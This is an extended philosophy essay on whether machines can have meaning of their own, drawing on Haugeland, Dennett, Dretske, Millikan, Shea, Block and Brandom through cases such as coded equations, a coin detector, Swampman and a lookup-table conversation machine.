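| 7 1 ÷ 9 2 × | 1 = 83 + 7 | 9 = 27 ÷ 3 |
| = ÷ 3 − 1 − 8 | 98 − 6 = 62 | 12 × 4 = 48 |
| = 6 1 = 0 4 0 | 90 = 94 × 4 | 10 = 16 − 6 |
| + 1 − 5 9 4 0 | 5 = 6 ÷ 3 × 4 | 5 = 4 + 7 − 6 |
| 8 4 − 1 × 5 = | 2 × 6 = 7 ÷ 9 | 8 − 4 = 3 + 1 |

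The first key produces things that look like equations, but they are all false. The second makes every one of them true. (It reads 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as =, ÷, ×, − and +, and it reads 6, 7, 8, 9, 0, +, −, ×, ÷ and = as the numbers 0, 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.)

Most keys do even worse than the first. Every equation needs an equals sign, and "1" is the only mark that appears in all six outputs, so any key that gives "1" another meaning fails. That eliminates fourteen of every fifteen keys and leaves about 87 billion. A codebreaker who kept eliminating keys this way would be learning something about the outputs.

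Haugeland gives several reasons for thinking that the second key isn't arbitrary. The marks themselves give no reason to prefer any reading, so a good reading has to stand out in some other way, and this one does because very few keys make the outputs true. The second key also lets people learn about numbers from the machine and use what they know about numbers to predict what it will print. If the machine has printed "7401" and is about to add one more mark, nobody could guess the mark from the shapes alone, and the first key is no help. On the second key the machine has written "9 − 6 =", so the next mark should be "×", which stands for three. His most important reason is that to interpret something is to make sense of it. We can understand an occasional false equation as a mistake, but a key that makes the outputs false at random hasn't given them a sense.

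This key differs from the labels on the wall because it makes a prediction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Copeland objects that someone has to make up the wall's labels after the event. A genuine description, like Haugeland's second key, fixes the labels first and then continues to fit what the system does. So the claim that the machine prints truths of arithmetic in code passes the same kind of test as the claim that it is running a certain program. Endicott similarly defends syntax by saying that a hypothesis about a system's symbols is well grounded if it goes on making sense of what the system does.

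But Haugeland's reading isn't quite as special as he makes it look. The marks "0" and "+" appear only in the fourth and fifth outputs. If we swap their meanings, so that "0" stands for five and "+" for six, those outputs become 10 = 15 − 5 and 6 = 4 + 7 − 5, which are also true. So at least two keys fit all six outputs. One more output could distinguish them. If the machine prints "+ 5 = 1 0", Haugeland's key gives 5 + 1 = 6, while the other key gives 6 + 1 = 5, which is false.

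More outputs won't eliminate every rival if we consider readings beyond the 1.3 trillion keys. Suppose someone reads every numeral as a negative number, and reads the signs for multiplication and division as instructions to multiply or divide and then change the sign of the result. "12 × 4 = 48" then means that −12 times −4, with the sign changed, is −48, which is true. Every true equation stays true on this reading, however many the machine prints. The reading is clumsier than the ordinary one, but it makes exactly the same predictions. So the outputs can show that most readings are wrong without showing that only one is right. Philosophers have raised the same problem about people's words, so it doesn't distinguish the machine from a person.

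Box B's strings are similar to the coded equations. A Martian who had never met Al or Bo might work out that the strings are English sentences in ASCII, and could check this by predicting the light for new strings. That discovery about the strings and the light would be as objective as anything the scientists learned by tracing the program.

But it wouldn't show that anything in the box *represents* whales. Searle could say that what the Martian has found would serve very well as a set of statements if someone used it that way, just as a rock shaped like a chair would serve as a seat. Haugeland doesn't claim more than this for his code. If someone copied the six outputs onto a sheet of paper, the second key would fit the copy as well as it fits the machine, and nobody would say that the paper has a belief about what 12 times 4 is.

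## Whether meaning borrowed from a maker is lesser meaning

Some of the philosophers in Dennett's fable say that Al and Bo were, in a sense, in the boxes all along, because they built the databases as models of their own beliefs. On this view, the meaning belongs to Al and Bo, and the boxes only carry it, as a letter carries its writer's meaning.

The principle behind this reply is that the box's meaning is derived and Bo's is original. The usual argument that some meaning must be original is that borrowing has to stop somewhere. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, points out that the word "cat" is plausibly about cats because it makes people think of cats. If those thoughts needed something else to give them their meaning, and so on without end, nothing would mean anything. The blog post *The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009) quotes Haugeland's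 comparison with a photocopied image. You can photocopy a photocopy, but there must once have been a page that didn't come out of a copier. Haugeland counts a thing's meaning as derived only if it comes from something else *with the same content*.

Box B fits this description well, because its entry about whales has the same content as the belief that Bo was recording.

Derived meaning isn't necessarily a lesser kind of meaning, just as a photocopied recipe is no less useful than the original. In a passage quoted in *Why doesn't the derived/non-derived distinction matter?* (2011), Menary says that even Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who defend the distinction, see no difference in kind between derived and underived content. Some of our own mental states may have derived content too. David Chalmers and Justin Fisher have suggested that imagination gets its content from perception. If you can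 picture a lemon only because you have seen lemons, nobody concludes that you are only "as if" picturing one.

An objector could still make the more modest claim that the box's sentences have meaning but the box itself doesn't mean anything by them, because all of their meaning comes from somebody else.

### The coin detector that went to Panama

In simple cases, it is easy to accept that machines only borrow their meaning, and many people conclude that no machine, however sophisticated, could have meaning of its own. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme and "not really an argument". They begin with an encyclopedia, which contains information only because people made it to use. If someone loaded its text into a computer that answers typed questions, a naive user might think there was a person at the other end, but the system would still be a tool. Box B is more or less this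 automated encyclopedia. A chess computer has goals that are a little more its own, such as beating you and hiding what it "knows", but it still seems to be only a toy.

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) recalls suggesting to Jerry Fodor that they approach error through a simple case, a vending machine that accepts a slug, or fake coin. Fodor immediately called the case irrelevant, agreeing with Searle that such machines have only derived intentionality, but Dennett went on to build an argument around the vending machine.

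An American drinks machine contains a device for accepting quarters. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state that Dennett calls Q, which "means" that a quarter is there. Some slugs also put it into Q. The laws of physics explain both cases equally well. We call Q a mistake when a slug causes it only because the people who design, own and use the machine want it to accept quarters.

Now suppose the device goes to Panama. The quarter-balboas that Panama issued from 1966 to 1984 have the same weight, thickness, diameter and metal as American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The unaltered device accepts them by going into the same physical state as before. But in Panama that state means that a quarter-balboa is there, and an American quarter is now a slug.

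Dennett says that when the device's meaning changes depends on why it is there. If the holder of Panama's Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it can detect quarter-balboas, it gets the first one right. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but the device can acquire its new meaning as soon as somebody sees that it is useful. Even if its counter still showed 1,435,792 coins from its years in the United States, that would not affect when the meaning changes.

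Few people will mind any of this, since the device is only a machine. Dennett, however, thinks that the same rules apply to people.

### Jones and the schmorses

Twin Earth is a planet just like ours, except that it has schmorses where we have horses. Only a biologist with special equipment can tell the two apart. Jones is taken there and shown a schmorse. Does he wrongly believe that he sees a horse, or rightly believe that he sees a schmorse? His words don't settle the question, because people on Twin Earth call schmorses "horses".

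Dennett says that Fodor, Searle, Dretske, Tyler Burge and Saul Kripke would all hold that there is a fact about what Jones believes, however hard it is to discover. Dennett denies that there has to be one. He thinks we can interpret Jones, as we did the coin detector, in whatever way makes best sense of him in his surroundings, and that if two interpretations do this equally well, no deeper fact makes one of them correct.

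Most people would probably say that Jones mistakes the animal for a horse on his first day, since everything he knows about such animals comes from horses. After thirty years of feeding and riding schmorses, his thoughts are presumably about them, and the change needn't have happened on any particular day. This shift does look like the coin detector's.

Dennett also describes a tribe who have a word, "glug", for the invisible gas that sometimes explodes in their marshes. All the glug they have come across is methane. When a visitor shows them acetylene, another gas made of carbon and hydrogen, they call it glug. They are wrong if "glug" means methane and right if it means any gas of that general sort. But they know no chemistry, and nothing they have said or done favours one reading over the other. Dennett seems right that there is nothing more to find out about which one the word means.

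This is a problem for anyone who thinks that our thoughts always have perfectly definite meanings. But the tribe's word definitely doesn't mean "whale". A word that is indeterminate between two meanings still has meaning, and the indeterminacy doesn't show that the meaning came from somewhere else. Burge agrees that what people's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings, but he insists that the thoughts are people's own and quite definite. So the cases of Jones and the tribe bear on how precise original meaning can be, but not on whether people have it.

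### A robot built to last until 2401

Dennett uses another story to argue about where our meaning comes from. You want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for over four hundred years. A capsule fixed in one place, like a plant, couldn't move if someone decided to build a road there, so you put it inside a giant robot that can travel, like an animal.

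You will be asleep, so the robot has to manage by itself. It must find energy, notice danger early and make new plans as conditions change. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots or form alliances with them. It will need to learn from its errors and keep track of its own internal states, and it will be able to report what it takes them to mean. Its projects may last a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might persuade it to give up its mission.

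If machines can only borrow their meaning, this robot never really plans, wonders or decides anything. But Richard Dawkins, the biologist, describes people and other organisms as "survival machines" for their genes. Dennett uses this to turn the principle against its supporters:

1. If a process designs something to serve the interests of something else, the thing it designs has only derived meaning.
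2. You designed the robot to protect you, so the robot has only derived meaning.
3. Natural selection designed people to preserve their genes.
4. So people have only derived meaning.

People who believe in both original meaning and evolution will want to reject the conclusion. The obvious way is to give up the first premise, but that premise was their reason for denying that the robot has meaning of its own. They can't exempt only themselves from it unless they can point to a relevant difference between themselves and the robot.

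One obvious difference is that engineers planned the robot, while nobody planned us. Dennett admits this, but it isn't clear why being unplanned should help people to mean things. A robot exactly like yours that had somehow evolved on another planet would behave the same way.

### What could genes lend?

A better objection is that natural selection has no meaning to lend, because meaning can't be borrowed from something that only behaves as though it had some. Dennett himself says that genes "could not be more stupid". They don't represent or work out anything, and calling them selfish is textbook as-if talk.

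Dennett replies that the designer is the slow process of natural selection, which he calls Mother Nature, and that genes benefit from the design but don't produce it. Selection can favour a feature for one reason and not another. For example, it favoured hearts because they pump blood, not because they make a noise. But Dennett also holds that selection involves no representation at all, so if our thoughts derive their meaning from it, that meaning comes from a process that has never represented anything.

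In a comment on the same 2009 post, Adams argues that Dennett confuses two kinds of derivation. A mind is *causally* derived if some process brought it into existence. A symbol's meaning is *semantically* derived if it comes from what another mind meant by the symbol. Your parents are the reason you exist, but it doesn't follow that the money in your bank account came from theirs. The first mind on Earth had causes but no earlier mind to borrow meaning from, so Adams and Aizawa say that all its content was original.

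Haugeland's definition leads to the same result. Bo believes that New York isn't the capital of Spain. For that belief to be derived from natural selection, selection would need a state with the same content, but it shaped Bo's brain long before Spain existed. Bo's belief isn't copied from anything in his genes in the way that the box's entry about Spain is copied from his belief.

These distinctions matter because Dennett's conclusion can mean at least four things: that people lack original intentionality, that they have only derived intentionality, that the two kinds don't really differ, or that nothing has original intentionality. These claims aren't all consistent. Saying that people have *only* derived intentionality is empty unless the two kinds differ. And if people do have only the derived kind, something must have given it to them, so it can't be true that nothing has the original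 kind. Dennett sees that the borrowing has to end somewhere. He says that if anything has original intentionality, natural selection "deserves the honor", and he likes the idea that the borrowing ends in something blind.

But if the series can end in something that represents nothing, it could just as well end one step later, with us. Mindless selection would then have produced creatures whose states have meaning that no other meaning explains, which is what most people meant by calling our meaning original. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose account of biological purpose Dennett relies on throughout, writes that "the root purposing here must be unexpressed purposing", which is consistent with ending the series either with selection or with us.

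The disagreement is about more than terminology, though. Dennett thinks that if our thoughts mean what they do because of what selection favoured, we have no special authority about what they mean, and sometimes there will be no fact about what they mean. Both consequences would follow whether we called the meaning derived or original.

The robot also has a stronger claim to meaning of its own than its critics expected. Suppose that in 2250 it comes to recognise a kind of landslide that you never thought of, and learns to avoid it. It can't have copied that content from your thoughts, because you had no such thought. According to Adams, a machine with a mind would need symbols that mean something *to it* because of its own dealings with its environment. The robot seems to have some, but the box doesn't. The box can produce a sentence that copies none of Bo's thoughts, since he may never have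 thought about whether houses are bigger than peanuts. But it takes "house", "peanut" and "bigger" from him, and it has had no dealings with either houses or peanuts. So whether a machine's meaning is its own depends on how much of the meaning its maker put in and what has happened to the machine since, not simply on whether it has a maker.

### A frog swallows a pellet

Many philosophers think that history explains how anything comes to have meaning. They begin with error, because a state that couldn't be wrong about something doesn't seem to be about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If a state represented whatever causes it, Joan's state would mean "cat or small fox", because foxes sometimes cause it, and she would be right. The same reasoning would rule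 out any other mistake.

A frog will snap at a small, dark, moving thing. This is usually a fly, but if an experimenter tosses a lead pellet past the frog, it will swallow that too. The signal from the frog's eye is then false if it means "fly" but true if it means "small dark moving thing". We can always avoid attributing an error to the frog by describing what the signal means vaguely enough. A theory of meaning has to explain why some of these descriptions are wrong.

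Fred Dretske distinguishes between natural and functional meaning. When someone presses the button by your front door, the ringing of the bell has the natural meaning that someone is there. If a short circuit makes the bell ring, the ringing doesn't have that natural meaning, because nobody has pressed the button. So natural meaning can never be false. But the bell still has the function of showing that someone is at the door, so its ringing has the functional meaning that someone is there, even when this is false.

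People gave the bell its function, so its functional meaning is borrowed. To explain original meaning, Dretske needs functions that don't depend on anyone's purposes. Natural selection seems to provide some. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down into the oxygen-poor mud where they thrive. A bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This seems to be a case of natural misrepresentation, but only if the magnets' function is to indicate where there is little oxygen. If their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they performed it perfectly. Dretske didn't think natural selection could settle which function the magnets have.

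### Learning, and two objections to it

He proposed that learning could. Suppose a bird learns to recognise hawks by their outline, then by their cry, then by other birds' alarm calls, and could go on learning new signs. No fixed list of signs would then cover everything that could put it into its hawk-detecting state. These signs have the hawk in common, so the state's function is to indicate hawks. On this account, the survival robot could acquire original meaning in its first days or years of service, although it couldn't have any when you switched it on.

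Fodor made two objections to Dretske's theory. The first is that Dretske must separate the period in which a state is acquiring its meaning from the period in which it can be wrong. If a child who is learning the word "dog" calls a fox a dog, she may have made a mistake, or she may still be settling what she means by the word. Fodor asks what marks the end of the learning period. His second objection is that, on this theory, nothing innate could have a definite meaning.

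The lack of a clear end to learning is less of a problem than it seems, because learning can be gradual, just as growing tall is. Even while the child is learning, her uses of the word don't all count equally. Her parents smile when she says "dog" to a spaniel and correct her when she says it to a fox, so she acquires the habit because of the spaniels and despite the fox. That is a reason to leave foxes out of the word's meaning. It doesn't settle whether the word covers an odd breed of dog or a wolf that she has never met, so some vagueness will remain. Slater, however, argues in *Naturalizing Semantics* that learning doesn't make misrepresentation possible in the way Dretske needs.

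The objection about innate states is harder to answer. Before it has learned anything, a newly hatched cuckoo looks around the nest for other eggs and tries to push them out. Dretske was willing to say that no beliefs or concepts are innate, but denying all content to a hatchling's perception of an egg is a serious drawback for a theory. Dennett adds that the restriction to learning is unmotivated. If trial and error in one bird's life can give a state its function, trial and error among its ancestors should too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske later seems to have dropped learning as a requirement for all content, though he still thought it necessary for the kind that explains behaviour.

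### Functions that come from success

Millikan's account covers both cases. A thing's proper function is, roughly, whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because pumping is why there are hearts. To find out what a signal means, Millikan looks at the system that uses it. The system that shoots out a frog's tongue exists because it fed earlier frogs, and it fed them when the signal coincided with food. So the signal means that food is there, and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

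A signal can mean something without being right most of the time. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. Many alarms may be false, but the slap means danger because diving was useful when there *was* danger. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* applies the same idea to monkeys that run into trees at one call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls mean leopard, eagle and snake because those are the dangers each response suits.

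Other philosophers in this tradition disagree about the frog. Karen Neander objects that a frog's eye can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have been selected for doing so. She thinks the signal means "small, dark and moving", so the frog was right about the pellet. The signal can still be wrong, as when a frog with brain damage snaps at the experimenter's hand.

An invented species, the kimu, illustrates the disagreement. A mutation makes kimu enjoy seeing red, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state that sends a kimu uphill represents an absence of snorf. But a kimu might never have seen a snorf, and would walk into a crowd of them to reach a red flag, so it is hard to believe that it is thinking about snorf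 at all. On Neander's account, the state represents red, which fits the kimu's behaviour much better. These philosophers disagree about what a state means, but they agree that its history gives it a meaning and makes error possible.

Shea's more recent account adds a requirement about present abilities. An outcome is what he calls a task function only if the system can produce it from different starting points and in different conditions. The outcome must also be there because of its past success, meaning that natural selection favoured it, the individual learned it from feedback, or it helped keep the individual organism alive. For example, a bacterium that meets a rising level of a harmful chemical tumbles in a random new direction, and it is still alive to do this partly because it did so before. The system's internal states represent things if they carry information about the world, or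 mirror its structure, in a way that helps explain these successes.

Deliberate design can also give a machine task functions, but Shea leaves it out of his account of underived meaning because a design depends on what the designer was thinking. He restricts his theory to fairly simple, unconscious representations, such as those that guide a reaching hand, and sets beliefs aside. So even if he is right, extending his theory to Bo's belief about whales would take a further argument.

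History is a good candidate for the difference between people and boxes, because we can find out whether something evolved or learned without first deciding whether it means anything. History also bears on meaning, because it explains how a state can be wrong.

### Swampman

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, particles come together to form an exact physical replica of him. This Swampman greets Davidson's friends and makes what sound like witty remarks about philosophy, and no one can tell the difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on the theories of Millikan, Papineau, Dretske and Neander, none of his states are true or false, and he doesn't even believe that he is wet. As Lalor notes in *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, the case counts against all four theories.

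The lightning could just as well make a replica of Bo, with an identical brain. This Swamp-Bo would sort sentences exactly as well as Bo does. Anyone who says that only history makes meaning genuine has to say that Swamp-Bo's verdicts have no more genuine meaning than a dry lawn has genuine thirst.

One reply is that our intuitions about Swampman mislead us. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye results from a long process of selection, so we can't help seeing his eyes as *for* seeing, and we credit him with thoughts in the same way. This may explain our intuition about his eyes, but it is less convincing about his thoughts, because we can judge those by his behaviour as well as his appearance. When a lorry comes towards him, he jumps out of the way, and "He saw it coming" explains this as well as it would if Davidson had jumped.

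Millikan and Neander compare their theories with the discovery that water is H₂O. People in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but there couldn't have been any. Perhaps we can likewise imagine a Swampman with beliefs although there couldn't be one. The comparison is imperfect, because water's hidden structure explains how it behaves now, whereas Swampman behaves just like Davidson without the supposedly essential history. Still, some kinds do depend on history. If lightning made a perfect replica of your daughter, it wouldn't be your daughter. The comparison with water doesn't show whether having a belief is more like being someone's daughter or more like being able to swim.

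Papineau instead says that his theory is only about what meaning is in the actual world, where there are no Swampmen, so it wouldn't matter if a merely possible one had beliefs. Peter Schulte replies that this leaves unexplained what meaning *is*. If Swampman could have beliefs without a history, then belief must be something more general than the historical property, and we still don't know what.

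Consciousness makes things harder for all of them. If Swampman's brain is just like Davidson's, it is natural to think he has the same experiences. But if he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, which is already a state with content. Dretske denied that Swampman's experiences would have to match Davidson's. Neander and Papineau allow that the experiences might match, but argue that a being can be conscious without its states being about anything.

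Some philosophers avoid the problem by defining functions without reference to history. Bence Nanay says, roughly, that a trait has the function of doing whatever would help its owner to survive and reproduce. On this view, Swampman's eyes have functions from the start. Shea objects that almost anything might help an organism survive, given enough lucky accidents, so organisms would have far too many functions. He also points out that what a trait *would* achieve can't explain why the organism has it.

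Shea's own theory reduces the problem without removing it. Swampman has no task functions when he steps out of the swamp, but he starts to acquire some once jumping out of the way has kept him alive, or once he has learned from a few mistakes. Within a week he would have states with meaning of their own. It is still odd that his tenth jump should involve meaningful states and his first should not, when the two look the same and have the same physical causes. I expect most people are surer that Swampman sees the lorry than that any theory of functions is true. If so, a suitable history may be enough for meaning, but it is doubtful that meaning requires one.

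### Where history would draw the line

Suppose nevertheless that the right kind of history separates genuine meaning from borrowed or as-if meaning. Dretske's early theory and Shea's would then sort the cases as follows, provided each case also meets Shea's requirements about present abilities.

| Case | Did selection shape it? | Has it learned from results? | Meaning of its own, for Dretske? | Meaning of its own, for Shea? |
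|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box B | no | no | no | no |
| The robot when you switch it on | no | no | no | no |
| The robot a century later | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A newly hatched cuckoo | yes | no | no | yes |
| Swampman on arrival | no | no | no | no |
| Bo finding his way around a room | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Box B falls on the wrong side of the line because Bo typed in everything it has. It keeps a copy of each string it receives, but it never revises a verdict in response to a bad outcome. A box that did, and whose later successes depended on those revisions, would be on the same side as Bo. The line therefore doesn't separate people from machines, and anyone who wants to exclude all machines needs a different criterion.

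What a learner learns can be its own even when someone else decides what it gets rewarded for. A handler decides this for a sniffer dog, and we don't think the dog only borrows its recognition of explosives. The people in Shea's examples learn to touch the right part of a screen because experimenters reward them with points and money. Shea says we can explain what they have learned without first explaining why money works as a reward. If that is right for people, then anyone who says a machine's learning doesn't count, because its meaning comes from the purposes of the person who decides what to reward, needs a reason to demand more of a machine.

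Copies are a harder case. Suppose a robot spends ten years learning to avoid landslides, and a factory then copies its memory into a thousand new robots. The new robots have learned nothing themselves, but they have these states because the states worked in the first robot, much as an animal inherits an instinct. Swampman, by contrast, resembles Davidson only by coincidence. Dretske's early theory would group the copies with box B, while Millikan's seems to group them with the cuckoo.

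Bo's case raises the same sort of difficulty. He learned from a teacher or a book, rather than by trial and error, that New York isn't the capital of Spain, and he later told the box in much the same way. If being told makes a belief borrowed, then most of what anybody knows about geography is borrowed. It seems more natural to say that Bo made the fact his own when he learned it, because he could connect it with other things he knew, act on it and question it. But then he differs from the box in what he can do with a sentence once he has it, as well as in where he got it.

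## Whether internal organisation and the giving of reasons make the difference

Once Bo has learned that whales are mammals, he can work out that they breathe air, explain this to a child, and reconsider if a biologist disagrees. Perhaps abilities like these make his verdicts genuine. If so, we need to know how box B arrives at its answers and what it can do with them.

### A machine that looks everything up

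Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that would converse as well as a person without thinking at all. Block uses it to argue against the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

There are only finitely many strings of sentences that someone could type in an hour. Block imagines a huge team of programmers going through them and keeping every string that reads as a conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the kept strings that begin with it, picks one at random and types that string's second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the strings that begin with all three sentences, and so on. It never makes a silly reply, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and one of the programmers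 thought of any clever pun it makes.

Block's objection to the machine is that it processes information in the most elementary way. This differs from the complaint that the machine borrows its meaning, because Block says it would be just as unintelligent if a cosmic accident had produced its tapes. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He doesn't require machines to work as we do, and would count Martians as intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours.

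One objection is that nobody could build the machine. The psychologist George Miller estimated that English has about 10^30 grammatical sentences of twenty words. Suppose that 10^15 of them make sense and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred. That gives 10^1500 strings of sentences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition, and that a possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He seems right, but the size still matters when judging an actual machine, because anything that keeps up a good conversation for an hour must be doing more than looking up whole conversations.

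Dennett made the objection about size in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. He proposed that sensible replies show intelligence only if the system produces them without an exponentially growing search, in which each extra sentence multiplies the work. Block answers that this is already a condition on what goes on inside the system, which is what he was arguing for. He adds that human brains may only postpone this growth, and that a cleverly trimmed version of his machine might too. He also reports that Dennett accepted the amended definition, so even Dennett didn't think that equal performance settles everything.

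Hanoch Ben-Yami replies in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005) that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This reply works only if the behaviour reveals that lack at some point. A two-hour conversation would expose a machine with one-hour strings, but the programmers could in principle write longer ones, and people can't talk forever either.

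### Three ways to build box B

Box B could work in at least three ways:

1. A *verdict table* lists every sentence with a colour beside it.
2. A *database box*, like the one in Dennett's fable, stores some truths and deduces others.
3. A *self-correcting box* also changes its entries when new information contradicts them.

The verdict table would be much smaller than Block's machine, because box B judges one sentence at a time. By Miller's estimate, it would need 10^30 rows for the twenty-word sentences. If one carbon atom could store one verdict, those rows would weigh about twenty tonnes. But a team filling in a billion rows a second would need over two thousand times the age of the universe to finish. In practice they would have to build something like the database box to fill in the table.

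Suppose the database ranks a thousand kinds of animal by size, using 999 entries that each record that one kind is bigger than the next one down. By following the chain, the program can judge all 999,000 sentences of the form "X are bigger than Y". Suppose also that Bo has mistakenly put blue whales at the bottom, just below fleas. He corrects this by deleting the entry that puts fleas above blue whales and adding one that puts blue whales above the animal at the top. These two changes reverse 1,998 verdicts. In the verdict table he would have to change all 1,998 rows separately, and if he missed one, nothing in the machine would conflict with the uncorrected row.

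This is a good reason to say that the database box contains something that stands for the place of blue whales in the order. Many verdicts depend on it, they go wrong together when it is wrong, and correcting it corrects them all. The verdict table has nothing between a sentence and its colour that could have this role. Its rows still have derived meaning, as the entries in a printed list of answers do.

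There is no sharp break between the two machines, though. Bo could start with the table and replace all the rows about size with one rule, then add another that treats "Whales don't fly" and "No whale flies" alike, and carry on until few rows were left. No single replacement would turn the machine from a table into something that represents animals.

The self-correcting box also resolves contradictions in its database. In December 1991 it receives a report that Abuja is the capital of Nigeria, which conflicts with its entry for Lagos and its rule that Nigeria has only one capital. Haugeland thinks that a rational system should tend to remove such conflicts by "altering or eliminating one of the offending parties". The box can't accept every string it gets from box A, because many of them are deliberately false. It needs another source of news and some way to decide which sources to rely on.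 But representation doesn't begin with the ability to correct entries, because the news could only contradict the old entry if that entry was already about Nigeria's capital.

Organisation works fairly well as a principled difference. Engineers can find out how a machine works without first deciding whether it means anything, and shared parts help to explain how a state can be wrong. It is less clear how to use organisation to sort new cases. Block says that thought requires a certain "richness" of processing and wishes he could say more about what this is. He also suspects that a robot could calculate all your replies from a complete theory of your psychology and still not think your thoughts, so complexity alone isn't enough for him. But because the box in Dennett's fable isn't a table, Block's argument about the table doesn't count against it.

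An infant passes this test easily. She can recognise her mother by face, voice or smell and respond in the same way, so she isn't relying on a separate rule for each sight and sound. The person in Block's example, who memorises replies in Chinese without knowing the language, rightly fails. Bo is a harder case because he probably knows by rote that seven eights are fifty-six. He retrieves the answer much as a lookup table would, yet he clearly means it. He could check it by counting, and he would object if someone said that seven eights were less than fifty. So the test has to apply to everything Bo can do with a sentence, not just to the process that produced one verdict.

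### The parrot and the reporter

Bo's ability to check and object is close to what the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought essential. Robert Brandom, in *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, explains the idea with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person who reports red things. Reliability alone isn't much, since iron also responds reliably to its surroundings by rusting in some and not in others. The person also knows that a red thing is coloured, that a scarlet thing is red, and that a thing can't be red and green all over. The parrot makes no connections between such sentences.

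On this view, a remark has conceptual content because of its place in "the game of giving and asking for reasons". It can be a reason for saying something else, and people can ask for reasons for it. The inferences that connect remarks needn't be purely logical. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom gives the example of inferring that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh from the fact that Pittsburgh is west of Princeton. This inference is good because of what "east" and "west" mean. Someone who never saw that it was good wouldn't have understood the words, so nobody can have just one concept.

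The theory also helps with the problem of the frog, whose signal might mean "fly" or "small dark moving thing". Suppose a physicist has learned to report mu mesons, a kind of particle, at a glance by looking into a cloud chamber. She responds just as reliably to the hooked vapour trail the particle leaves and to the image on her retina. Brandom says that her report is about the particle because of what follows from the report, for example that the thing reported is much smaller than a finger, which doesn't follow from a report of a vapour trail.

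The database box is better than the parrot in this respect. If it has an entry saying that whales are mammals, it can accept "Whales are animals" and reject "Whales are fish". But it can't defend a verdict, because it has only three lights. Bo could partly fix this with a printer that lists the entries behind each verdict, such as "Whales are mammals" and "The only mammals that fly are bats". If someone then asked why it counts whales as mammals, it could only point to the entry. Bo would soon run out of reasons too, and say that he learned it at school, but he could also say what would change his mind.

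Brandom requires a speaker to know what follows from a claim and also to endorse it, which means taking responsibility for it. He illustrates endorsement with Sellars's story of John, who works in a tie shop. When the shop gets electric lighting, John keeps calling blue ties green. He learns to say "It looks green" instead, which expresses his inclination to call the tie green without vouching that it is. The woman in the sealed room could be equally careful and say that Lagos was the capital when her encyclopedia came out. Box B can't qualify its answer in this way, so it turns on the red light for Lagos just as it does for whales.

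If a two-year-old says "The house is on fire", we don't usually think she is claiming that it is, but if a five-year-old says it, we ask how she knows and what we should do. Brandom doesn't think any precise amount of skill turns noises into claims. The community decides when to hold a speaker responsible, much as it decides how old someone must be to take out a mortgage, even though some seventeen-year-olds understand loans better than some twenty-two-year-olds.

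That makes the parrot example less useful to someone who wants to exclude machines in principle. A machine could acquire the skill, and if the community decides the rest, Al and Bo can demand a reason for its refusal to count the machine's outputs as claims. Brandom could answer that there is no point in holding something responsible if it can't correct its behaviour. That is a good reason to exclude the database box, but not the self-correcting one.

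We can test someone's skill at inference without deciding what their words mean, as long as we can see which sentences they accept together. Endorsement is harder to test this way, since we hold the five-year-old responsible partly because we think she knows what she is saying. Inference clearly bears on meaning, but Block's conversation machine gives an excellent answer to "How do you know?" only because somebody wrote one in advance. If Block is right about the machine, producing good reasons isn't enough for meaning. Something in the speaker must also connect the reasons with the claims, so the proposal about reasons depends on the one about organisation.

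Like the parrot, infants and two-year-olds can't give reasons, so on this view they don't make claims. Brandom (2018) accepts this, because he is explaining only the kind of meaning that matters for "sapience", as opposed to the sentience we share with many animals. An infant can therefore see a red ball without being able to claim that it is red. If a machine can't give reasons, then, that shows only that its states aren't claims, not that they represent nothing.

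Rote learners are a mixed case. A pupil might learn to say "Quarks have colour charge" and conclude that quarks would look colourful under a microscope, although colour charge has nothing to do with visible colour. Brandom would presumably put him close to the parrot. Most people would say that he has said something true about quarks but doesn't understand it. Anyone who says this about him needs a reason not to say at least as much about a box whose database contains some physics and which draws the right conclusions from it.

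### Caring about being right

In 1981, Haugeland suggested, on little more than intuition, that only something that cares can mean anything. He later argued for a version of this claim, and he outlines the argument in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), an interview with Costas Pagondiotis. Like the philosophers who appeal to history, he wants to explain how a thought can be wrong about something. His example is science, where theories are at risk because they rule out most of the results that an experiment could conceivably produce. He argues that someone who didn't "give a damn" when observations conflicted with their theory couldn't be a scientist.

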